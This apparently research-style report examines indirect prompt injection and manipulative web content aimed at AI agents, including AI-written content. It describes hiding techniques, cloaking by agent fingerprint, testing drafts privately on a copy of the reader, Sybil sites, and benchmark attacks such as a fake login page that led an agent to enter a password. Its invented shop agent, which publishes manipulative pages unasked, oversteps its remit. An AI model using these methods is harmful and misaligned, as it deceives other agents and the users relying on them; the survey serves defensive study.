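# Web content written by AI agents to manipulate other AI agents

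## How an AI agent reads web pages and why they can steer it

This report covers text that one AI system writes and puts online to change what another AI system answers or does. An AI agent is a language model that works on a task over several steps by calling tools such as a search engine, a browser or a payment service. Many agents are also retrieval-based, meaning they fetch outside documents while they work and base their answers or actions on them. Anyone who can get such an agent to read a document has some chance of influencing the agent.

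The best-known way to steer an agent through web content is indirect prompt injection, in which an attacker places an instruction in outside content so that a model reading it follows the instruction. *Not what you've signed up for* (Greshake, Endres and colleagues, 2023) gave the first full statement of the idea, with human attackers in mind. An AI author may have an advantage over human attackers, since it can perhaps predict how the model will react. Both depend on reaching the model by the same route, which begins with an ordinary request.

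### From a request to an answer

Suppose someone tells an agent to find a good coffee grinder for under £100 and order it. The agent will usually start by searching, and rarely in the user's own words. Google's *Introducing AI Mode in Australia* describes a "query fan-out" technique, in which the company's AI search product breaks a question into subtopics and issues many queries. For the grinder, that might mean separate searches for reviews, prices, noise and spare parts. Each search gives a page written to match it another chance to reach the agent.

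A search engine then ranks the results and the agent opens a few of them. An attacker's page must rank well enough for an agent to open it before it can steer the agent. Greshake and colleagues expected attackers to use search engine optimisation, which means writing pages so that they rank well. A newer practice, generative engine optimisation, means writing pages so that AI search and answer systems select, cite or recommend them. Honest grinder shops have as much reason to do this as dishonest ones.

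Next, the agent's software downloads the chosen pages. The server first sends headers, which the browser never displays, and then HTML, in which the words are mixed with markup tags, scripts, styling rules and comments. Most of this is useless to a model, and there is a lot of it. *Building Browser Agents* (2025) gives the example of a text box labelled "Total Weight (kg)" that can take more than 100 lines of nested HTML. So developers cut the page down before the model gets it. Some keep only the plain text. Others use the accessibility tree (the structured outline of a page that a browser prepares for screen readers), a screenshot, or both. The method can differ even between one company's products. According to rhyannonjoy, who tests such tools, the fetch tool in Anthropic's Claude API puts page text straight into the main model's input, whereas in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent,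 another model summarises the page first.

The format in which a model receives a web page affects how often it follows instructions injected into that page. Khodayari, Acharya, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, took 100 different injections from real web pages and gave each page to 13 models in four forms, with a request for a summary. Models followed the injected instruction in 3.9% of runs on plain text, 1.1% on full HTML, 1.1% on a structured snapshot of the rendered page, and 0.2% on the raw server response. Khodayari and colleagues attribute the gap to clues in the markup that somebody hid the text, which are lost when the markup is stripped. Part of the gap is an artefact, because the HTML and raw versions were so long that models failed in 20.3% and 25.8% of runs. The snapshot is a fairer comparison, since only 3.5% of its runs failed, and its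 rate was still more than two thirds lower than that of plain text. The models were only writing summaries and had no tools, so these rates may not carry over to full agents.

The remaining page content, including the grinder reviews, joins the user's request and the developer's instructions in the context window, which is the text a model has available at one moment. The model uses this text to produce either an answer or a tool call, such as placing the order. The result of a tool call is added to the same window and the model continues from there, so a sentence it read early on can still influence it several steps later. Greshake and colleagues found that in most of their demonstrations, an injection continued to influence the model for the rest of the conversation.

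### Why the model has no firm boundary between a request and a page

Databases had a similar-looking problem called SQL injection, in which an attacker types a database command into a form field and the database runs it. Programmers fixed this with parameterised queries, which send the command and the user's input to the database separately, so that it never interprets the input as a command. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, written for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre in December 2025, David C explains why no equivalent fix exists for language models. A model receives one sequence of tokens (words and pieces of words) and predicts the next one, and that operation doesn't distinguish instructions from data. David C thinks it is quite possible that nobody will ever fully mitigate prompt injection. Fortune (2025) quotes OpenAI as calling a full solution unlikely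 for its own browser agent.

Developers label the user's words with one kind of tag and the output of tools, including web pages, with another. They train models to treat the user's words as requests and tool output as information. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) describes such labels, along with delimiters and written warnings, as useful engineering practice that does not create a hard security boundary.

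Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026), in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, looked for the reason inside four open models. They wrapped identical passages of ordinary web text in each of five role tags and trained a simple classifier to tell from a model's internal activity which tag surrounded a passage. Because the words were the same under every tag, the classifier could learn only the tag's effect on that activity. They then took 200 real conversations and put the users' words inside the tag for tool output. The classifier gave these passages a 76% to 88% probability of being user text, depending on the model, and never more than a 20% probability of being tool text, so the models' internal activity reflected how the words sounded rather than the tag around them.

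Ye and colleagues also measured how strongly the planted command registered as the user's across 1,000 attempts to make an agent send a private file to an outside server. The success rate was 2% in the group where the command registered most weakly and 70% in the group where it registered most strongly. The four models are mid-sized (20 to 120 billion parameters), and whether the largest ones work the same way is an open question.

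Models do not obey every instruction they read, despite the lack of a boundary. OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) reports that an early attack could be as simple as editing a Wikipedia article to include direct orders to visiting AI agents, which models would often follow. Newer models follow such orders less often, and attackers have turned to methods closer to social engineering. In a 2025 attack, researchers outside OpenAI wrote an email that read like a colleague's follow-up to a meeting. It claimed that the recipient's assistant had full authorisation to look up an employee's details and submit them to a "compliance" system. The attack worked on ChatGPT in half of the tests with one particular user request. Training can make a model less likely to follow commands that appear in the wrong place, but the model is still only predicting from the text which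 commands are suspect.

In early 2023, the term "prompt injection" was a few months old, and most people pictured a user typing tricks into a chatbot. Greshake and colleagues examined what would happen if someone other than the user supplied the prompt. They argued that once an application retrieves documents, processing a stranger's text comes close to running a stranger's code. An attacker could put the text on a page that a search will return, email it to an assistant, get the user to paste it in, or plant a short instruction that makes the model fetch a longer one. The effects they listed included data theft, fraud, slanted summaries and self-spreading messages. In *Compromising LLMs*, Simon Willison, a programmer who often writes about prompt injection, called their paper the most thorough review of such attacks he had seen.

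They also tried the attacks on mock applications and on Bing Chat, Microsoft's search assistant, which turned a conversation into search queries and then wrote an answer with citations. In one session, the planted prompt told the assistant to learn the user's real name and to persuade "without raising suspicion", but specified no technique. When the researcher playing the user mentioned being a journalist, Bing Chat asked whether he wrote under a pen name or his own. The demonstrations included no count of how often each attack failed, but they showed that such attacks could work in a publicly released product.

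### A test page about bin collections

A small test from September 2026 shows both versions of a page side by side. In *Hidden prompts in web content*, Adrian Saxton (2026) describes putting a fake council page about bin collections online and then asking his home-built system of agents about it. The page listed an annual subscription of £52, £40 for a second bin, and collections on Tuesdays in the north of the district and Thursdays in the south. It also contained six instructions for any AI assistant that read it, five hidden from human visitors and one visible.

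| On the page | What a person saw | What the model received |
|---|---|---|
| Prices and collection days | The text | The text |
| Note addressed to AI assistants | The text | The text |
| Block with the style "display:none" | Nothing | The text |
| White words on a white background | Nothing | The text |
| Element one pixel in size | Nothing | The text |
| Comment in the HTML | Nothing | Nothing |
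| Alternative text of an image | The image | Nothing |

This pattern arises because a text extractor keeps the text in the HTML but does not apply the styling rules that tell a browser to hide a block, shrink it or colour it white. The extractor does not count comments and image descriptions as text, so it dropped the two instructions placed there. At least one of the other four concerned the model's answer to the user. A person saw a price of £52, while the model saw the same price and, a few lines further down, a request to tell the user that the subscription was free. The remaining requests on the page were to write a file, run a command, create a task, start another agent and email Saxton's configuration files to an outside address.

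Whether a hidden instruction reaches the model depends on where it is hidden and which software reads the page. Bing Chat read the injections that Greshake and colleagues hid in HTML comments, although an instruction hidden in a comment did not reach Saxton's agents. PDF files can also carry hidden instructions. *What Users See Is Not What Models Read* (2026) tested tools that extract text from PDFs and found that two, PyPDF and PDFMiner, preserved every hidden injection because they copy the file's text layer without checking whether a human reader could see the text.

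Saxton asked his question from his phone, through a run set up like his scheduled jobs, and through a research agent that could run commands, write files, create tasks and send email. In all three cases, the AI gave the right prices and days, listed the four instructions as untrusted text and followed none of them. He checked afterwards and found no new files, tasks, emails or agents.

That is a good result for the model, but a limited one, because it comes from one page on one system, and the page made requests that no council would ever make of a resident's assistant. Saxton does not rely on it. He points out that the next page will have different wording, and he prefers limits outside the model on what an agent may do after reading a page.

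### Author, target and method

It helps to sort such content by who wrote it, whom the author aimed it at, and how it is supposed to work. These distinctions are easy to conflate because the most alarming case combines an AI author, a single victim and a subtle method. Most real cases have at most one or two of these features.

A person may write the manipulative text, like the job applicant in David C's article who hides a line in a CV telling the screening model to approve it. A person may also have a model write it, as Ye and colleagues did when they used a second model to generate the text they planted in some of their experiments. Or an agent may write it on its own. In an invented example, an agent runs a grinder shop's website under a general order to raise sales. It works out that many customers now send agents to buy for them, so it writes a comparison page to sway those agents and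 publishes it without anybody having asked for such a page.

Only the shop's page is agent-authored content, which means text that an AI agent composed and published itself. When a researcher or a fraudster has a model write a paragraph, the model does the writing and perhaps contributes some of the ideas, but the person still chooses the goal and the victim and decides whether to put the text online. Without such a person, the agent makes those decisions, and it can make them at any hour and for any number of readers. Text that an agent distributes but didn't write doesn't count either. In one demonstration by Greshake and colleagues, an email assistant read a message containing an injection and forwarded the injection to the user's contacts, but a person had written it.

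OpenAI's *Understanding prompt injections* describes the attacker as a third party, neither the user nor the AI in the conversation. That third party could be another AI, but it is hard to tell whether an AI wrote a given injection. Khodayari and colleagues sorted the injections they found by whether a site's operator, a contributor or a commenter had put them there, but a model could have drafted the text in any of these cases.

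Some web text is written for any AI that reads it. Some site owners include lines such as "If you are an AI, include X in your response" to catch automated visitors. Saxton found an example that isn't hostile, in which a software vendor uses its documentation to ask any AI reading it to fetch an index file first. Other text is written for a class of agents. For example, some job candidates plant praise of themselves for hiring software to find. Text written for one agent is rarer. Khodayari and colleagues found sites that send instructions in headers named "X-ChatGPT" or "X-OpenAI", with three hosts for each.

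Targeted content, in the strict sense, is content that its author has fitted to one agent, model or deployment. Adding a product's name to an instruction is a weaker form of targeting, since the rest of the wording may be the same for everyone. A site can also target visitors by cloaking, which means serving one version of a page to some of them and another version to the rest. Surveys are needed to measure how common these practices are on the public web, but a survey's crawler would tend to miss cloaking.

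The attacks described so far have all used instructions, apart from the false claims in the email. A content attack uses false, slanted or selected information to mislead the agent, and contains no instruction. If Saxton had hidden the line "Annual subscription: £0" in white text, his agents would have seen two prices and no command to be suspicious of. *When File Ingestion Misleads Language Models* (2026) reports five similar attacks in Office documents, which exploit differences between the text a program extracts and the text a person sees. None of the five contains an instruction, and they misled all eight chat assistants and coding agents tested.

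The two methods can overlap. The email about employee records contained instructions for the assistant, but it relied on a false statement about what the assistant was allowed to do. OpenAI concedes that, for a filter, catching this kind of attack is the same problem as detecting a lie, often without the context needed to recognize it.

Only a test or an incident report can show whether an attempt worked. Researchers usually report an attack success rate, the share of trials in which the agent did what the attacker wanted, but they define success differently from study to study. Khodayari and colleagues counted a success when a model followed an injected instruction while summarising a page, even if it only switched to German. In their agent trials, Ye and colleagues counted a success only when the agent had sent the private file. The 3.9% from the first study and the 70% from the second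 are therefore not directly comparable.

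## Theory of an author who can predict its reader

Security researchers usually begin with a threat model, which is a statement of who the attacker is, what the attacker can do and know, and what needs protecting. For web content aimed at AI agents, the usual attacker resembles the job applicant with the hidden line in a CV. A person writes one piece of text, puts it where software will find it, and hopes. Five assumptions lie behind that picture:

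1. The author does not know the reader.
2. Pages are costly to write.
3. Every visitor gets the same page.
4. The attack is a command.
5. Separate sources are independent.

Fraudsters were breaking some of these five assumptions with fake reviews and cloaked pages long before language models existed, but each assumption holds fairly well for a human author with limited time. An AI author could weaken all five, some much more than others.

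### The author does not know the reader

Someone who writes for AI agents can often test a page on a copy of its intended reader, which a con artist cannot do with a human victim. Many agents run on one of a few models, which anyone can rent by the call or, if the model is open, download. The author gives the same model a draft page along with a plausible request, such as the one for a coffee grinder, and checks how it responds. If the draft fails, the author writes another. Doing this by hand is tedious, but researchers have already built attackers that automate it. If the author and the reader run on the same model, the author's own reaction to a draft is a rough test.

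Suppose each draft has a 1% chance of working on the author's copy of the reader. The chance that 200 independent drafts all fail is 0.99^200, or about 13%, so the author has about an 87% chance of finding at least one that works. A defence that stops 99% of attempts therefore offers little protection against an author who can make 200 attempts in private.

That calculation overstates the author's chance of success. The copy never exactly matches the real agent, because the author doesn't see the developer's instructions, the user's request or the other pages in the real agent's context window. If a draft that works on the copy has a 30% chance of working on the real agent, the 87% falls to about 26%. The drafts are probably not independent either, since a model that writes 200 persuasive pages tends to repeat itself.

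Randomness can be a bigger problem for the author. Models usually choose their words partly by chance, so a page may succeed on one reading and fail on the next. Suppose each of the 200 drafts succeeds on a random 1% of readings. Testing each draft once still gives the author an 87% chance of seeing at least one success, but the chosen draft will work on only 1% of real visits. Testing helps only if some drafts are better than others. If each draft has a 1% chance of being one that works on half of all readings, and the rest never work, then testing each of the 200 once has about a 63% chance of finding a draft that will work on half of real visits. The author can also retest promising drafts to separate quality from luck, which takes only a few more model calls.

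*Game Theory with Simulation of Other Players* (Kovařík, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2023) analyses games in which one player can pay to simulate the other and learn what it will do. In the main example, Alice has $100,000 and is considering letting a company's AI manage it. If the AI cooperates, she and the company split a $50,000 profit, but the company may have told it to take everything. Without simulation, Alice walks away. If she can pay $7,000 to run the AI in a sandbox first, there is a second equilibrium (a situation in which neither side gains by changing its own strategy). In this equilibrium, the company cheats 7% of the time and Alice runs the simulation five times out of six. On average, this leaves Alice $16,250 better off than walking away, and the company $25,000 better off.

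This result is encouraging, but in the example the person who simulates is also the person at risk, while on the web the author simulates and the reader is at risk. A result about zero-sum games, in which one player's gain is the other's loss, is more relevant. Kovařík and colleagues prove that in these games the option to simulate never hurts the simulator or helps the simulated player in equilibrium. In their example, each player picks a number from 1 to N, and the simulator wins only if the numbers match. If N is 100, the simulator would normally win 1 time in 100, but wins every time with free simulation.

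Prediction can also hurt both sides. In another of their examples, two people could start a profitable business together, and one of them would then protect the profits with a password. If the other can easily simulate the choice of password, the person who would choose it refuses to start the business. Something similar could happen with shopping agents. A user who expects any unfamiliar shop to be able to predict and exploit an agent may stop sending agents to such shops, and the honest ones would lose sales too.

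The theory assumes that only one side can predict the other. This fits the web well, because the author can run a copy of the reader and the reader usually has no copy of the author. The assumption of perfect prediction fits badly. Kovařík and colleagues assume that a simulation captures everything about the other player, even the outcome of random choices. They point out that the simulated agent must be the same one that the simulating player will actually meet, and that it must be unable to tell a simulation from reality. The theory also leaves out the risk that a model provider will notice hundreds of similar test pages coming from one account and block the account.

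*Game Theory with Simulation in the Presence of Unpredictable Randomisation* (Kovařík, Hammond and colleagues, 2024) drops part of the perfect-prediction assumption. In its rock-paper-scissors example, a robot picks each move with a probability of one third. An opponent gains nothing by learning those probabilities, but would win every round by learning the robot's actual next move. An author who tests pages on a copy of the reader learns something like the probabilities.

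A shopping agent could vary which sources it opens and in what order, which would make the rest of its context window harder to guess. But it shouldn't order a grinder at random, because some grinders are better than others. Randomising does no harm in rock-paper-scissors because no move is better than another.

Kovařík, Hammond and colleagues also prove that learning the probabilities does not improve social welfare in any game where the simulated player's action can depend on the simulator's. An agent that reads a page before acting is in the simulated player's position. The theorem therefore gives less reason to expect trust between authors and readers, but it does not rule out that an author could use the probabilities to exploit a reader.

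### Pages are costly to write

An attacker's profit from a page is the number of visits, times the success rate, times the gain from each success, minus the cost of the page. Suppose agents visit a page 5,000 times, the attack succeeds on 1% of visits, and each success gains the attacker $3. The page brings in $150, so the attacker loses $50 if it cost $200 to write and makes $148 if it cost $2.

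The break-even points matter more than the profit. At 3 cents a visit, the $200 page needs about 6,700 visits to cover its cost, and the $2 page needs 67. A page about replacing the burrs on one make of grinder may never get 6,700 visits from agents, but it might get 67. Cheap writing therefore makes it profitable to pursue narrow targets that a human author would have ignored.

Even when text is cheap, the attacker still needs a domain, a reason for a search engine to rank it, and a way to avoid getting caught. Visits are the hardest to get, because anyone else can write $2 pages too. If 100 attackers compete equally for the same 5,000 visits, each gets 50, takes in $1.50 and loses 50 cents.

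The theory of how publishers compete for search rankings is called competitive search, which is also the title of a 2022 paper by Kurland and Tennenholtz. It treats publishers as players in a game, where their documents are their moves and the search engine's ranking function determines who does best. Publishers repeatedly revise their pages in response to the rankings. *Competitive Retrieval* (2024) cites an earlier result for publishers who do not know exactly what the ranking function rewards. If each tries to limit how much it could regret its choice, the game has an equilibrium in which publishers copy the content of whatever ranked highest before. An AI author could do this for thousands of searches at once and repeat it whenever the rankings changed.

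*Stability in Competitive Search with Results Diversification* (2026) assumes that publishers rewrite their pages in response to rankings, which fits the web. It also assumes that publishers know the ranking function, but real search companies keep theirs secret. Another unrealistic assumption is that a publisher's interests match the user's. That may be a reasonable simplification for studying ordinary publishers, but it leaves out anyone whose page is meant to mislead.

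Competitive search also covers only the ranking of pages, while an agent then reads the page and acts on it. *Learning Dynamics of Strategic Publishers in Generative AI Ecosystems* (2026) addresses strategic publishing in generative AI settings, and other researchers have run ranking contests between language models.

### Every visitor gets the same page

Phishing sites have used cloaking for years, showing security scanners a harmless page and victims the phishing page. *AI Agent Traps*, a 2026 paper by Franklin, Tomašev and colleagues at Google DeepMind, describes a version that targets AI agents, based on a 2025 study by Zychlinski. A script on the server examines the visitor's browser attributes, network address and behaviour, and looks for traces of automation software. If the visitor seems to be an AI agent, the server sends a page that looks identical but contains a prompt injection.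 A person who later opens the same link to check it will get the page without the injection.

A human attacker could do all of this too, but might keep only two or three versions of a page, while a model could write one for every common agent and test each on a copy of that agent beforehand. The model could also use what the visit reveals about the user. An agent that opens a page about grinder noise probably has a user who cares about noise, so the server could send the version in which the shop's own grinder is the quiet one.

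A server that targets agents by fingerprint can identify the calling software, but not what the user asked for or what else the agent has read. It can also misidentify a visitor and send the manipulative version to a person or a scanner. Some agents work through an ordinary browser on the user's computer, so their requests look much like the user's. Others read a stored copy from a search index, so they get whatever version the crawler got. Defenders can check for targeting by fetching a page under two identities and comparing the results, although harmless pages can also differ because prices and adverts change between visits.

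Franklin and colleagues point out that a regulation requiring agents to disclose their identity to websites would help honest sites know whom they are dealing with, but it would also save attackers the work of fingerprinting them.

### The attack is a command

Most defences against indirect prompt injection look for instructions in places where instructions do not belong, so a content attack can slip past them.

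*How Adversarial Environments Mislead Agentic AI?* (2026) tested agents with citations of nonexistent papers, each leading to another and eventually back to the start. Agents fell for the most plausible ones 55.4% of the time. Once inside the loop, they used between 44% and 73% of their retrieval budget on the nonexistent papers. The models tested included GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which are now old, so the exact rates may not hold for current agents. The experiment still shows that a page can waste an agent's effort without telling it to do anything.

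An attack can work even without a false statement. *Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011) explains how, using the example of a prosecutor and a judge. The judge wants to convict the guilty and acquit the innocent, while the prosecutor always wants a conviction. Both initially believe there is a 30% chance that the defendant is guilty, and the prosecutor chooses what kind of investigation to run.

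Without an investigation, the judge acquits everyone, because each defendant is more likely to be innocent than guilty. With a perfect investigation, she convicts only the 30 in every 100 who are guilty. The prosecutor can get more convictions from an investigation that also flags some innocent defendants. Suppose it flags all 30 guilty defendants and 30 of the 70 innocent ones. A flagged defendant is then as likely to be guilty as innocent, which is just enough for the judge to convict. She convicts 60 people, half of them innocent, even though she knows how the investigation works and the prosecutor reports its results truthfully.

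A grinder shop could do something similar by choosing which tests to run and publish. If every good grinder passes a test and many mediocre ones do too, the shop can report passes truthfully and still sell more mediocre grinders. The most profitable test is one where a pass is just enough to convince the buyer, so the shop needs to know how much evidence the buyer requires. The shop can only guess this for a human customer, but an AI author could measure it on a copy of the customer's agent.

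The theory assumes that one side chooses what information the other gets, which fits web pages well. According to Kamenica's (2019) review of the field, the most common version also assumes that the sender commits in advance to a rule for what to report in each situation, so the prosecutor cannot hide an inconvenient result. This second assumption does not fit web pages well, because a website's author can hide results or make them up.

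If the judge knew that the prosecutor could do this, she would ignore the reports, because they would all call the defendant guilty. Economists call messages that are free to send and impossible to verify "cheap talk". By the same reasoning, a rational shopping agent should ignore a shop's unverified praise of its own grinder.

Real agents may not be that rational. The judge in the theory updates her beliefs perfectly and always takes into account who is talking. A language model might simply believe a confidently worded page, which would let an author do better than the theory allows, even without commitment. The judge also hears from only one prosecutor, while an agent usually reads several pages. Competing pages limit what slanted evidence can achieve, at least when they include the facts it leaves out. Facts the agent can check for itself, such as the price at checkout, also limit it.

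### Separate sources are independent

An agent that finds the same claim on three websites has some reason to believe it. Suppose each site is wrong about a product 20% of the time. If their errors are unrelated, all three will be wrong together 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.8% of the time. If one author wrote all three, they are right or wrong together, so all three will be wrong 20% of the time. If one author wrote two of them, all three will be wrong 0.2 × 0.2 = 4% of the time.

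Those figures assume honest mistakes. A manipulator is wrong on purpose, and agreement among the manipulator's own pages tells the agent nothing.

People have always been able to run several seemingly unrelated websites, but giving each one its own style, back catalogue and a few harmless disagreements with the others takes a person a lot of work. A model can do it with very little. Security researchers call it a Sybil attack when one actor poses as many. Franklin and colleagues mention attacks on navigation apps in which fake drivers report false traffic data to steer real drivers into a jam. They also cite a 2025 study by Cui and Du, in which fake agents joined a group of AI agents and pushed it towards a wrong answer by exploiting the models' tendency to conform.

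Sources can fail to be independent even if nobody is coordinating them. If many honest sites draft their reviews with the same few models, they may repeat the same errors. An agent that runs on one of those models may also be more likely to accept those errors.

An agent's best protection is probably to check signals that are hard to fake in bulk instead of counting the pages that agree. These signals include how long a site has existed, whether it has been right before, and whether organisations that the author does not control vouch for it. The attacker also has to get all of the pages in front of the agent. One honest source that contradicts the others gives the agent a reason to look further, though it still has to work out which source to believe.

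### The classification in AI Agent Traps

Franklin and colleagues use "agent trap" for any content engineered to misdirect or exploit an AI agent that encounters it. They sort traps into six classes by what they target.

| Class | Target | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Content injection | What the agent perceives | A command hidden in a page's styling, comments or image data |
| Semantic manipulation | Its reasoning | Authoritative or emotional wording that slants a summary |
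| Cognitive state | Its memory and learning | False statements in a knowledge base that the agent searches |
| Behavioural control | Its actions | A command to send private data to an outside address |
| Systemic | Many agents at once | A fake financial report that sets off a wave of selling by trading agents |
| Human-in-the-loop | The person supervising the agent | A technical summary that looks harmless and that a tired reviewer approves |

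Three of the five assumptions fit classes in this scheme. Cloaking falls under content injection, attacks without commands under semantic manipulation, and Sybil attacks under systemic traps. Predicting the reader and writing with little effort have no class because they concern how the author works, not what the page does to the agent. An author with either advantage could use attacks from any of the six classes.

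The success figures in Franklin and colleagues' *AI Agent Traps* come from other studies. For content injection, the paper cites Verma and Yadav (2025), who put instructions in the HTML of 280 web pages and changed between 15% and 29% of the models' summaries, depending on the model. It also cites a benchmark by Evtimov and colleagues (2025), in which simple human-written injections partly diverted agents in up to 86% of scenarios. The agents completed the attacker's whole goal far less often, so reading 86% as the rate of successful attacks would overstate the danger.

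Chen, Xiang and colleagues (2024) steered agents more than 80% of the time by poisoning their memory or knowledge base. Zhao and colleagues (2024) succeeded 95% of the time on average by poisoning the examples or prompts that a model learns a task from.

The figures for actions vary the most:

- Chen, Hu and colleagues (2025) reached up to 93% with fake notifications on a simulated Android phone.
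- Shapira and colleagues (2025) got five web agents to leak files, passwords and other secrets in more than 80% of attempts, with commands that looked like help with the task.
- Triedman and colleagues (2025) succeeded 58% to 90% of the time in hijacking systems in which one agent directs others.
- Alizadeh and colleagues (2025) managed only about 20% on average with simple injections in a mock banking setting.

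Much of this spread could come from differences in the attacks, agents and definitions of success, so the numbers do not show which class is most dangerous.

Franklin and colleagues give no success rate for semantic manipulation, systemic traps or human-in-the-loop traps. This is a serious gap for the study of AI authors, because a model could produce slanted content that contains no commands, and large numbers of fake sources, with much less effort than a person.

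Sources also disagree somewhat about how real the less-studied classes are. The Decoder's *Google Deepmind study exposes six "traps"* quotes a post in which Franklin claims that the attacks "aren't theoretical" and that every type of trap has a documented proof of concept. But the paper he co-wrote describes systemic and human-in-the-loop traps as a more theoretical threat, and calls one kind of systemic trap, which splits a harmful instruction across several sources, "currently more hypothetical". The paper's wording seems closer to the evidence it cites. For human-in-the-loop traps, that evidence is one report of an incident in which hidden text made AI summarisers repeat ransomware commands as repair instructions, and an argument that injections could make agents insert phishing links.

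### What theory cannot show

The 1%, the $3 and the 20% in the calculations above are invented, and the conclusions depend on them. If drafts that work on a copy almost never work on the real agent, testing in private wastes money, but if they nearly always do, a defender who measures only single attempts will badly underestimate the risk. Game theory can't determine which is the case, because it depends on how particular models respond to particular text.

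Formal models are also hard to apply because their answers depend on what each player stands to gain or lose. Kovařík and colleagues prove that, for games in general, it is computationally hard to determine whether simulation leaves both players better off, even when all the payoffs are known. Hardly any payoffs are known on the web. A shop, a thief and a propagandist want different things from the same agent, and the agent's user may not notice a loss for weeks.

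The five assumptions also fit together less neatly for an attacker than they do in theory. An author who writes a separate version for each agent has to test each version separately, so 200 drafts split among 20 agents leave 10 for each. If each draft has a 1% chance of working, the chance of finding one that works on a given agent is under 10%. The author can test more drafts, but the page will then cost more than $2.

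Theory also cannot show that any AI agent has written such a page of its own accord. An agent could profit from doing so, but that is only a reason to look for cases. Success rates have to come from experiments, and Franklin and colleagues warn that many kinds of trap have no standard benchmark yet.

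## Experiments with instructions tailored to one agent

The calculations about testing pages in private used invented success rates, but experiments can measure some of these rates. Most experiments plant instructions, because researchers can easily tell whether an agent has obeyed one. Some attackers use the same templates on every agent, while others are language models that rewrite an instruction each time it fails.

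### A benchmark of fixed instructions

An attack that never adapts gives a baseline for judging attacks that do. *It's a TRAP! Task-Redirecting Agent Persuasion Benchmark for Web Agents* (Korgul, Yang and colleagues, 2025) tested agents on working copies of six popular websites, including Gmail, Amazon and LinkedIn. The agents had 18 everyday tasks, such as finding the details of a calendar event. The researchers planted messages in spots that an outsider could edit, such as the event's address, to get the agent to click a button or link leading to another site.

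The messages came from 35 templates, each combining one of seven principles from the psychology of persuasion, such as an appeal to authority, with one of five tricks known to work on language models. With 18 tasks, that made 630 runs per model. An attack counted as successful if the agent clicked.

| Model | Ordinary tasks completed without an attack | Attacked runs in which the agent clicked |
|---|---|---|
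| GPT-5 | 89% | 13% |
| LLaMA 4 Maverick | 22% | 17% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 83% | 20% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 61% | 27% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 61% | 30% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 67% | 43% |

Overall, the agents clicked in 948 of 3,780 runs, or 25%. LLaMA 4 Maverick also failed most of its ordinary tasks, so its low rate is probably not a sign of caution. An agent that gets lost may never reach the button. In 639 runs, an agent read the planted text and then reached its 35-step limit, though some of these agents might have got stuck without it.

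Korgul and colleagues counted a click as a success, which is a low bar. They chose it because an agent that arrives on an attacker's site will read whatever the attacker has put there, but their success rate does not measure what the agent did next. All six models they tested date from 2025, and their makers have since released newer ones.

### Which changes raised the rate

Each persuasion principle appeared in 540 runs. Appeals to what other people were doing worked in 172 of those runs (32%). Appeals to consistency, meaning the wish to act in line with earlier commitments, did about as well. Appeals to a shared identity did worst, at 18%.

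The choice of trick mattered about as much. Three tricks succeeded 30% to 31% of the time: adding a block of text that earlier research had found effective, planting reasoning steps for the model to continue, and giving many examples of the desired behaviour. A plain order to ignore earlier instructions succeeded only 15% of the time. Models also differed, with DeepSeek-R1 vulnerable mainly to planted reasoning and Gemini 2.5 Flash about equally vulnerable to three of the tricks. An author who knew which model would read a page could choose a trick that works well on that model.

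Agents clicked on buttons far more often than links. In a controlled test with one email task and 35 messages, each tested in both forms, three models clicked on 46% to 66% of the buttons and 6% to 9% of the links. Placement mattered even more. On the copy of LinkedIn, the agents had to find out where a job candidate was allowed to work. With three open models, messages in the "About" section of the candidate's profile succeeded 52% of the time, compared with 4% for messages in a random post in the feed.

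Korgul and colleagues also tested tailoring messages to the user's task. They changed at most a fifth of a message's wording, for example replacing "the content" with a reference to the details of the meeting. On a calendar task, clicks rose from 7 to 39 in 210 runs. On a food delivery task, they rose from 14 to 35 in 210 runs.

That is a large gain from a small edit, but it comes from only two tasks. Korgul and colleagues call them the two most vulnerable tasks in the benchmark. This is odd, because the untailored messages succeeded on them only 3% and 7% of the time, far below the 25% average. Rates that low can increase several times and still be modest. GPT-5's results hardly changed, rising from one click to two on the calendar task and staying at zero on the other.

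This kind of tailoring requires knowing the task but not the model, and the author can often guess the task from the page itself.

### An attacker that watches and revises

In *MUZZLE* (2026), Syros, Rose and colleagues gave the attacker's whole job to a group of language models. A person supplies a user's task, such as replying to open issues in a software repository, and a harmful goal, such as giving a stranger access to that repository. The system then works through a loop:

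1. It runs the target agent on the ordinary task and records every exchange between the agent and its model. It also runs the agent on the harmful goal as if the user had asked for it, to learn which steps the goal requires.
2. It lists the parts of the site that the agent noticed. It ranks them by how visible they are, whether an ordinary user could edit them, and how much text they can hold.
3. It puts a placeholder in the best spot and runs the agent again, which reveals where the planted text will appear in the context window. An attacking model then drafts an instruction to fit that context, tries it on the target's model, and rewrites it until the model's next step departs from the user's task.
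4. It runs the agent on the whole task with the instruction in place. A judging model decides whether the agent ignored the instruction, began to follow it, or completed the harmful goal.
5. If the agent read the instruction and ignored it, the attacking model writes a new one. If the agent never saw the full text, the system tries the next spot on its list.

The models choose the wording and placement, but the content is not strictly agent-authored because people still choose the victim and the goal.

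The tests took place in a sandbox with a code-hosting site, a forum, a classified advertising site and a database tool. The targets were two open-source browser agents, running on GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 or Qwen3-VL-32B. None had defences built specifically against prompt injection.

Syros and colleagues report 44 distinct attacks. Their tables add up to 44 complete successes in 100 runs, spread over ten harmful goals, so the figure is a better measure of how often the system succeeded than of how many different weaknesses it found. The most successful attack stole passwords on the forum. GPT-4o tended to hesitate when instructed directly to reveal a password, so the system set up a fake login page and presented it as a check that the agent had to pass to finish its task. The agent entered the user's password in four runs out of five.

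Agents often began to follow an instruction without completing it. In the 55 runs that paired GPT-4o with BrowserUse, one of the two browser agents, the agent began pursuing the harmful goal 43 times and completed it 18 times. GPT-4o sometimes returned to the user's task partway through, especially when the next step was irreversible. GPT-4.1 was more likely to continue, and it deleted the user's forum account in four out of five runs, compared with one out of five for GPT-4o.

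The design of the agent around the model also affected the results. Agent-E, the other browser agent, uses one model to plan and another to operate the browser. The planner's only feedback is whether each step succeeded, so it cannot detect when the second model is doing something else. On the code-hosting site, Agent-E completed the harmful goal in 7 of 15 runs, compared with 3 of 15 for BrowserUse, which uses a single model for both jobs.

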